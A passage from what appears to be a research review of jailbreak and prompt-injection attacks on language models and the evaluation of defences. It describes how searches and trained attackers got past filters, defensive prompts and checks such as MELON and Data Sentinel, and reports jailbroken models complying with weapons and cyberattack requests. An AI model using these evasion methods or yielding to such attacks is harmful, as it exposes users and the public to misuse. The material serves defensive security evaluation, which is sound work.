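AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that builds a library of strategies as it runs. JSB had the highest success rate on every target, but its lead over TAP was small on two of the three commercial models. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the most recent and most resistant target, quadrupling the number of queries raised JSB's success rate from 19% to 31% and TAP's to 25%. On the open models, the same increase raised JSB's success rate by only two percentage points, because it had already obtained most of the behaviours.

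It is not clear that the diagnosis explains JSB's lead. If the six conversations take turns, the first six queries are made without feedback, so only four out of ten could benefit from it. JSB was already ahead by 12 to 14 points on three open models after five queries. Its starting strategies are one possible reason, and how it picks its final prompt is another. Each attack submits one prompt for independent scoring, and if no reply reaches JSB's stopping score, JSB submits the prompt with the highest Jev score. A better judge would pick a better prompt even if the attack learned nothing from earlier replies.

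Switching to a weaker attacker model reduced JSB's success rate less than TAP's. When Vicuna 13B replaced Mixtral in attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, JSB's rate fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32%. Explicit instructions about what to try next may make up for an attacker model's poor ability to choose the next attempt.

### Practising on a safety classifier

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from RL-JACK, trains its attacker against a safety classifier. The attacker starts as BERT, a small language model from 2018, and is trained to replace a few tokens in a request. The reward is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The attacker then uses its replacements on chat models it has never queried.

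The chat-model tests used AdvBench requests and two judges, the classifier from training (Llama Guard 4) and OpenAI's moderation service. These are the shares of requests that led to a harmful reply:

| Judge | Target | RL-ATTACK | The same attack, untrained | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 2 7B | 18.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |
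| Llama Guard 4 | GPT-5.4 mini | 7.4% | 2.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.0% | 38.5% | 60.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | GPT-5.4 mini | 16.0% | 15.6% | 3.0% |

Chen and colleagues report that the trained attack beat PAIR in four of the six settings and used fewer queries in all six, averaging about 27 to PAIR's 45. But the untrained attack beat PAIR in the same four settings, with an average of 29 queries, so most of the advantage comes from the method of replacing tokens rather than from training. Training added about five points or less in five settings, not much more than the margin of error. Only the 19.5-point gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo was clearly larger. The results against GPT-5.4 mini don't show whether PAIR or RL-ATTACK is better, because the two judges disagree.

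RL-ATTACK is more effective against classifiers that reveal their confidence. In three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, it cut a classifier's accuracy to 2% or less with an average of 13 to 16 queries. The untrained version cut accuracy to between 2% and 6% with an average of 14 to 32 queries. Attacks that received only the classifier's answer, not its confidence, did about as well as RL-ATTACK but were allowed up to 1,000 queries. In these tests, access to confidence scores seems to save far more queries than training does.

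### Do the budgets match?

All five methods leave some preparation out of the cost that they report:

| Method | Queries counted | Left out of that count |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | One per test request | 9,036 practice queries |
| IHO | 512 per behaviour | At least 92,160 training queries for each target |
| JCB | All queries to the target | Writing the seed prompts, and judge calls |
| JSB | 10 per behaviour | Designing the strategies, and calls to the attacker model and the judge |
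| RL-ATTACK | 17 to 34 per request | Training on 16,776 prompts, and a search over 99 training settings |

Leaving out preparation is reasonable when estimating how many suspicious queries a provider will see from an attacker who practised elsewhere, but it understates the effort an attack takes. Chen and colleagues argue that training queries matter little because they go to a cheap model on the attacker's own hardware. That is true of one training run, but the search across 99 settings took about 1.7 million prompts if they trained each setting in full. It found no setting that was consistently better.

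*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) instead measures an attack by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to create a jailbreak. This puts work on the attacker's own machine and work by the target on the same scale. The researchers also required every attack to get past the same filter, which blocks text with very rare pairs of neighbouring tokens. The filter's statistics come from a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and its threshold lets through 99.9% of normal prompts. They retuned each attack to pass the filter, so that none lost merely because its original design ignored it.

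The ranking differed greatly from one based on query counts. Across ten open models, an attack called PRS succeeded on 82% of behaviours after retuning, GCG on 24% and PAIR on 13%. PRS starts with a hand-written template, tries random changes to a suffix, and uses the target's output scores to keep the ones that help. It had the highest success rate and took the least computation. PAIR uses few queries, but each of its prompts requires a large attacker model to read the conversation and write a new attempt, which takes far more computation than changing a token at random.

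Boreiko and colleagues conclude that token-search attacks clearly outperform attacks that use a language model to write prompts. But PRS needs output scores, so the conclusion doesn't extend to most leading commercial models. Their comparison also counts only operations, so it omits the human work of developing the template, which may be the most valuable part of the attack. It gives no extra weight to queries that might alert the provider.

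IHO also looks less efficient when measured by computation. The published estimate for reaching a 30% success rate is 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per behaviour, which covers writing 11 prompts. Writing the 92,160 training prompts takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly 140 times the published figure for each of the 60 training behaviours. This excludes the target's replies, the judge and the training itself. If PAIR's computation is also corrected to one round per prompt, IHO recovers the prompt-writing computation used in training only after about 2,000 behaviours. The figure of 230 behaviours, calculated from target queries, is a better guide when the target's replies use most of the attacker's resources.

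### What these attackers still can't do

Most of these methods choose from a fixed list. The bandit attack has 70 jailbreaks, JCB has its seed prompts and JSB has six strategies. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may be unable to discover anything outside its library. IHO can generate unlisted prompts, but only within 32 tokens and only in directions that raise the judge's score. None of the methods can use a series of failures to develop a different kind of attack. The bandit attack also treats every jailbreak as equally easy to use and sends a single message each time, so it can't build up to a request over a conversation.

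Shukla and colleagues also assume that the target stays the same while the attacker learns. The developer of a commercial model may update it in response to attacks, so what an attacker learned last month may no longer be true. The continual attack is meant for this situation, but the researchers tested it only on targets that didn't change.

EXP3's guarantee allows for results that change over time, but it offers little help because regret compares the attacker with the best *single* jailbreak. Suppose jailbreak A works on 90% of requests until the developer blocks it halfway through, and jailbreak B works on 90% only after that update. Each would succeed on 45% overall, so an attacker who also succeeds on 45% has zero regret. An attacker who switched from A to B at the update would reach 90%. EXP3 would be slow to switch because A's weight has grown with every success, and B's weight must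 catch up before EXP3 is more likely to choose B. No algorithm can guarantee to keep up with the best sequence of jailbreaks if the target can change in any way at any time. Shukla and colleagues suggest extending their method to lists that gain new jailbreaks over time, but have not tested this.

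## Why do defences that stop fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones?

A developer can tune a defence until it stops any fixed set of attacks, but an attacker can then change the attacks. Researchers working on image classifiers learned this repeatedly between 2017 and 2020. In many tests of language-model defences, researchers have since made the same mistake of relying on fixed attacks.

### The lesson from image classifiers

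An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One detector caught 98.5% of the altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the network with the detector built in, the attack succeeded every time with only about 10% more distortion. Against attacks designed for them, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

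*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Most attacks on images follow the gradient to find changes that cause an error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient. The images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual attack could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues replaced steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations, or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The developers of one randomised defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but averaging over the randomness reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that held up had trained the classifier on adversarial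 examples.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all 13 of the recent defences it examined, even though nearly all new defence papers by then included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. Developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the defence papers and used well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be designed for a particular defence.

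*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that a fixed procedure could find weaknesses that the original evaluations of many defences had missed. The procedure, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Three use gradients, and the fourth is a random search that needs only output scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, which matters because three of the four attacks fail badly on some models. In one case, the accuracy measured with one of these attacks was 89 percentage points higher than with the best of the four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without randomness and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

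AutoAttack became the common test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that a public leaderboard called RobustBench had used it to rank more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy for each model, since a tailored attack may do better than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test, so their results are compatible with a weaker version of Tramèr and colleagues' claim, that a fixed procedure can catch common mistakes but passing it doesn't show that a tailored attack would fail.

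Language models still have no equivalent, as *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* points out in proposing IHO as a step towards one. The problem is much better defined for images, because the attacker may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount and a program can check whether the label is wrong. With language models, the attacker can rewrite the prompt in any way, gradients are a poor guide to which words to change, and someone has to judge the reply.

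### Why moving second is an advantage

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can replace a key quickly, but it can't easily replace a cipher that all its units use. Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Security researchers still make this assumption, so they normally give the attacker a full description of the defence they are testing.

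Most defences for language models have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. If an attacker learns how a filter works, the developer has to train a new one. A developer can keep the design secret for a while, but a test that relies on this secrecy measures both how good the defence is and how well the secret is kept.

The order of moves matters even without secrets. Suppose there are two attacks, A and B, and a filter can block only one of them. If the attacker commits to A first, the developer blocks A and the success rate is zero. If the developer commits first, the attacker uses whichever attack the filter lets through, and the success rate is 100%. Write *s*(*d*, *a*) for the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*. In general,

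$$\max_a \min_d\, s(d,a) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a\, s(d,a)$$

The left side is the success rate when the defender moves second, and the right side is the rate when the attacker does. The defender moves second on a benchmark of published attacks, because the developer can look at the attacks while building the defence, but the attacker moves second after release.

Choosing a filter at random for each query would halve the success rate of a single attempt in this example, but an attacker with five attempts would still succeed at least once 97% of the time.

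Athalye and colleagues also note that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists.

### The attacks on 12 defences

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences in 2025 were worse than tests of image defences had been a decade earlier. Developers mostly reused fixed lists of old prompts, or ran a general attack such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence. The researchers chose 12 defences of four types: defensive instructions added to the prompt, extra training, filters, and hidden checks. All their attacks follow the same loop:

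1. **Propose:** write some candidate prompts.
2. **Score:** send them to the defended model and measure how close each one came to the goal.
3. **Select:** keep the most promising candidates.
4. **Update:** use them to change how the attack writes the next batch.

GCG and PAIR also fit this description, but Nasr and colleagues chose the method and the scoring to suit each defence.

Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search against most of the prompt-injection defences. A language model, Gemini-2.5 Pro, was given a selection of earlier attempts with the agent's responses and wrote eight new ones. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no score would have made the search nearly random. The program kept the best attempts of different lengths and kinds so the search would not settle on one idea too early. The search could use up to 800 queries per test case.

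The table shows results on 80 test cases from AgentDojo. The static attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. The medians cover only successful searches, so they understate the effort an average case takes.

| Added defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro: static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
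| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

MetaSecAlign is a separate model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, so it is not in the table. Its developers reported a static ASR of 2%. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the static template and 96% with the search. For the original Llama model, the figures were 35% and 100%. The training therefore stopped most of the static attacks but almost none of the adaptive ones, though it raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37.

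The static test was more misleading for some defences than for others. On Gemini, it correctly showed that Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor did very little. It was badly misleading for PIGuard and MELON, which stopped every static attack but failed against the search in most cases. On GPT-5 Mini, it was useless for comparing defences because the static attack never worked, even with no defence.

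The search also succeeded least often on GPT-5 Mini, in 47% to 81% of cases. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several searches run in parallel, would raise these rates, but they did not test this. Their claim that defensive instructions give no more robustness than having no defence is true on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 75% without it, a larger difference than chance would usually produce with 80 cases.

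The researchers used reinforcement learning to attack the other defences, two of which target jailbreaks. The attack succeeded on 98% of the HarmBench behaviours tested against RPO, an automatically optimised safety instruction, and on all of those tested against circuit breakers.

### Why the fixed tests were misleading

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. These reminders can help when the injected text is unrelated to the task, but the search found text that made the attacker's goal look like part of it. Reminding the model of the task then gives it no reason to ignore the injection.

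Defences that rely on extra training are often tested on attacks that resemble their training data. The developers of MetaSecAlign trained it on injections built from templates, and AgentDojo's static attack is another template, so a low score may only show that the model has learned to recognise this kind of text. Circuit breakers have failed in a similar way against white-box attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and then succeeded every time on both released models.

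*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. Training has given image models real robustness only when the developer generated new attacks against the model throughout, and only against the kinds of attack used.

Filters learn from examples of harmless text and known attacks. Known attacks tend to be conspicuous, so a filter can score well by detecting obvious signs, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. But many of the successful injections read like ordinary office messages, and a filter that blocked them would also block a lot of legitimate text. These filters already block too much. Gemini completed 74% of its legitimate tasks without PIGuard and 39% with it. PIGuard's resistance to the search therefore came with a large loss of usefulness, and a version tuned for everyday use might resist less.

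The hidden checks rely on injections disrupting whatever the model is doing, as the injections in the original tests did. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues rewarded their attacker for text that changed the user's task but still let the model repeat the key, and the attacker learned to produce such text.

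MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from the data. The search found injections that took effect only in the first run. On Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of MELON and in 95% with one.

### Was the test fair to the defences?

One objection is that real attackers would have less information. The search received each filter's confidence score as well as its decision, and the reinforcement-learning attack used the target's output scores, which most commercial models no longer reveal. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows how a defence works, not that they have measurements they couldn't obtain.

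This objection is weak for three of the four filters, because anyone can download them and read their scores. The MELON result also suggests that knowing a defence's design helps but is often unnecessary. Participants in the same team's competition also broke the defences without knowing which ones they faced.

The objection is stronger for prompt injection in practice. Someone who hides instructions in an email does not usually see what the recipient's agent does with them. They could build a similar agent and test injections on it, but the experiments do not show how often an injection developed on one agent would work on another.

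A second objection, that almost anything breaks if the attacker has unlimited computing power, applies less to the search attack than to the reinforcement-learning attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left computation unrestricted, and Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Even without a limit, the search medians in the table are between 13 and 110 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. The reinforcement-learning attack trained a private model that had no safety training, and few attackers would have such a model.

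*AutoDojo* (2026) tests an adaptive attack that uses a small number of calls to a language model to improve each injection and does no training. PIGuard stopped every static attack on GPT-4o-mini, but even with this limited search, 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded. That is well below the 49% to 71% in Nasr and colleagues' tests, although the models and test cases differ.

The most important objection is that Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which make the agent plan before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the plan might allow the agent to open the email and write a summary but not to send anything. Hidden instructions in the email can't add a step, so the attack would be certain to fail in most of the test cases. Nasr and colleagues reply that these defences suit a limited range of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.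 An agent can't plan every step in advance if the user asks it to do whatever the email requests.

These defences may be limited in usefulness, but they can still be effective where they apply. *AutoDojo* compared ten defences and found that some still gave protection under its adaptive attack, especially those that restrict the system around the model. The failure of all 12 defences is strong evidence against relying on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, but much weaker evidence against defences that limit what the model can do after it has been fooled.

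Researchers have begun to test defences against adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests its defence against six black-box attacks that adjust to the target, including TAP. Such attacks are resource-intensive, so the six cover only 40 test cases, while the static benchmark has 560. If an attack failed on all 40, its true success rate could still be about 7%. The six are also existing methods, so the warning from Tramèr and colleagues about reusing old attacks applies here too.

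### Ten attempts against a layered defence

Even a simple attack can expose the limits of a fixed test. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) uses a version of PAIR with a small attacker model, Mistral 7B, which gets ten attempts per behaviour in a single conversation. The researchers call this attacker adaptive, but in this report's terms it is an adapting attack, because they did not redesign it for each defence.

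Their own defence has two layers. The first marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder of the safety rules. The second has the same model reread its reply in a fresh context and replace it with a refusal if it looks harmful. An earlier version applied the first layer only to requests that a classifier had flagged as risky. The classifier failed to flag 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the researchers removed the classifier.

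The static test sent each of 300 HarmBench requests once. These are the success rates:

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B: static | Ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B: static | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The attacker's success rate was lowest against the layered defence in every column, but on Qwen the attacker still obtained almost half of the behaviours. In the static test on Llama, the safety reminder and Spotlighting looked equally good, yet after ten attempts the attacker had succeeded about twice as often against Spotlighting.

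Most of the increase on Qwen came from having more attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 behaviours without showing the attacker any replies, only that each attempt had failed:

| Defence on Qwen | Static | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Both layers | 11 | 41 | 48 |

When the attacker read the replies, it obtained two more behaviours without a defence and seven more with both layers. Neither difference is statistically significant, though a sample of 100 could easily miss a modest benefit. Repetition alone could explain a rise of this size. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success on every behaviour, ten attempts would obtain 64% of them, more than the 45% the attacker achieved against the layered defence.

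Judge errors may explain part of the rise, because false alarms add up over repeated attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues say these errors don't affect their comparisons because one classifier scored everything. That argument is reasonable for comparing defences with each other, but not for comparing success rates after one attempt and after ten.

The second layer, which checks replies, accounted for most of the improvement over Spotlighting in the static test on Qwen. Without it, the attack success rate would have been 18.3% instead of 9.7%. The first layer caused most of the wrongful refusals. The full defence refused 19.6% of a set of safe but alarming-sounding requests on Qwen, up from 9.6%, and 25.6% on Llama, up from 8.0%. The check on replies caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. A defence that only checked replies might therefore be a better trade-off,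 but the researchers did not test one. The check also depends on how well the model recognises harm in its own output, which may be why the defence held up so much better on Llama.

Bayoumi and colleagues offer other researchers the 664 prompts that beat a defended model, for use in testing new defences. Replaying these prompts would be another static test. When the team took the prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen and sent them to Llama behind the same defence, only 7% worked. A developer who saw this result might think the defence was strong, but an attacker who wrote new prompts for Llama would do better against most of these defences.

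### When a static attack is enough

A fixed attack can still provide clear evidence when it succeeds. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, asked it for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every plain request. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort.

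The team also developed two attacks of its own, which took about 45 and 150 minutes. Both succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the extra work did not raise the success rate. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its replies were more than superficial compliance.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have had an attack success rate of 0% on a benchmark of plain requests and 100% on one that included the old jailbreak. One working prompt is enough to show that the safeguards fail, whereas a score of 0% shows only that the tested prompts don't work. DeepSeek also can't fix copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

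Other models have withstood much more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, for less than an estimated $14,000. This is much better evidence than the failure of a list of old prompts because FAR.AI made a sustained attempt to break the models, but an attacker with more money or a different method might still succeed.

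## How do real attackers work, and what do the automated methods leave out?

Most of the attacks described so far are programs, but people attack models too. Evidence about human attackers comes from prize contests, jailbreaks posted online, and developers' reports of misuse. Contests record failures as well as successes, but the participants have permission and risk nothing. Online posts show which prompts anyone can copy, but people mostly share the ones that worked. Misuse reports describe attackers with real victims, but only the attackers that a developer caught and chose to write about.

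### What contests show about attackers

Nasr and colleagues believe that experts working by trial and error routinely do better than automated attacks. They cite HackAPrompt, which set its participants a series of prompt-injection tasks; Tensor Trust, a game in which players attack each other's defences; and Gandalf, in which players try to get a password out of a model.

Three later datasets are larger or more detailed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of activity on Crucible, a platform where users try to break protected language models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest, held by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to make AI agents violate their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes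 a later Gray Swan contest that covered only prompt injection. In most of its scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it.

| Contest | People | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, 2024–25 | 1,674 | 214,271 | 4,214 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4% |
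| Gray Swan, prompt injection only | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

Most attempts failed, but people who kept trying often succeeded. Crucible's users solved 49% of the challenges they took on. In the prompt-injection contest, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of 13 models, but participants obtained 13 of 37 behaviours from it.

Skill and effort varied widely. On Crucible, 41% of users never solved anything. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active user made 37,698, about 18% of all attempts. In the prompt-injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues grouped nearly identical successful attacks. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which together worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours and on nine models. An average over participants is therefore a poor measure of what the best ones can do.

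The attacks that beat the most resistant models also transferred best to other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, worked on Opus. The researchers suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to get past strong safety training. They acknowledge that participants adapted successful attacks from one model to another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

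Attacking an agent in a contest is easier than in real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants in the prompt-injection contest saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker would have to find this out. But the participants could plant only one piece of text per attempt and could not build on the agent's response.

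Contest results also depend on who takes part. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform, launched in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. In October 2026 the company opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. These attacks take more technical knowledge to set up than fooling a chatbot does, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A falling success rate in future contests could therefore mean that models have improved or that fewer skilled attackers took part.

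### Five hundred people against one search

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated evolutionary search. Over 500 people took part in their contest, which used tasks from AgentDojo. The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

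The 100% figure treats all participants as one attacker. If 300 people try a scenario and each has only a 1% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The search, by contrast, ran only once per scenario. If its failures were due to chance, three runs would raise its success rate from 69% to 97%, but if it failed on the same scenarios every time, more runs would add nothing. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect that repeating the search would help a lot, but they did not test this.

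Individual participants did about as well as the search. Only three tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, so even these scores are rough.

The paper reports that people needed fewer queries than the search, but it compares the best participant, who used as few as 50, with the search's limit of 800. When the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The queries are also not equivalent, because a person may think for several minutes before sending one.

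The contest's success rates per attempt are a poor guide to how well the defences work. Nasr and colleagues ran each challenge with and without a defence. In 17 of the 30 comparisons across models, the success rate was higher with the defence. For example, it was 33% with the Protect AI filter on one version of Gemini and 13% without it. The two challenges probably drew different people, or the same people at different stages, since the filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The scoring also rewarded short prompts, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variations after succeeding.

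Mulla and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that automated attacks succeed more often than manual ones. On Crucible, users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only about 5% of attacks on a challenge involved automation. However, users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and more persistent. The researchers' rules also labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who lost interest after three attempts counted as a failure for manual attacks. The data therefore don't show how much automation helps a given person. The researchers also work for the company that runs Crucible.

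"Human" and "automated" attackers are often the same people, since in more than half of the automated cases the user had also worked by hand. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, with people devising the strategy and programs carrying it out.

### Shared jailbreaks and reported misuse

Shen and colleagues studied jailbreaks that people had posted online. Mulla and colleagues cite that study and one by Inie and colleagues as evidence that attackers treat each prompt as a new puzzle and change their techniques as defences improve. Collections of posted jailbreaks are good evidence of what an unskilled person can find, but weaker evidence of how people search, because they leave out most failures. They also don't show whether anyone used a prompt to cause harm.

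Sharing matters because it lets people use an attack without needing the skill to invent it. FAR.AI's testers, for example, broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an old jailbreak they had copied from social media.

Misuse reports show that attackers often want more from a model than a single harmful reply. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an espionage group backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations, including financial institutions and government agencies. According to the summary in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. A test that counts individual harmful replies would not measure whether an attacker can keep a model working through a whole operation like this.

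Oathout and colleagues, who test models for the company Scale AI, score each conversation as a whole because attackers invent cover stories and divide a job into parts that each look harmless. Three partial answers that add up to a working tool therefore count the same as the complete tool.

Attackers can also switch to a more permissive model when one refuses. In September 2026, the same team sent 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful and usable answers to 44%. The closed frontier models all stayed below 16%, and two of them stayed below 1%. The requests were single messages and a language model judged the answers, so the exact figures may be off, but a gap this large would be hard to explain by judge error alone. How much switching helps an attacker depends on whether the more permissive model is capable enough for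 the job. The espionage group used a leading company's closed model even though open ones were available.

### Do longer conversations help?

Most automated attacks send the target one message at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, whereas people usually hold a conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied how much difference this makes. Experienced testers used a chat window to try to elicit 240 HarmBench behaviours from four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. They had up to 30 minutes per behaviour, and as many as three people tried each one.

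People obtained 70% of the behaviours against CYGNET, a closed defence on which earlier automated attacks had scored 0%. On the three open defences, they beat six automated attacks combined by 20 to 65 percentage points. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and 92% of them needed more than one message. In the conversations the team published, the attacker sent about five messages on average.

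This is strong evidence that the earlier tests had overstated the defences' robustness, but it doesn't show that the human attackers succeeded because they used conversation. They also had professional experience, a choice of three randomness settings and no limit on queries. The automated attacks ran with default settings and all used a single turn. Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as a direct comparison of people and machines. They also note that human attackers cost far more. At 30 minutes for each of 240 behaviours, one person could spend up to 120 hours on each defence.

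A conversation gives an attacker more context to build on, but it also gives them more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering of the conversation. But if each attempt succeeds 35% of the time, at least one of five separate attempts would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). This assumes the odds are the same for every behaviour, and retries would achieve less if they vary. The conversation may have helped, but the two success rates alone aren't enough to show that it did.

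Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested how far five multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. They first ran each attack as its inventors had designed it, with up to 50 messages to the target. They then allowed ten messages, limited the retries and banned restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results on GPT-5 for 159 HarmBench behaviours:

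| Attack | When it writes its prompts | Up to 50 messages, own judge | Up to 10, own judge | Up to 10, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | In advance | 81% | 46% | 11% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | In advance | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| XTeaming | After each reply | 57% | 32% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | In advance | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| Crescendo | After each reply | 24% | 25% | 18% |

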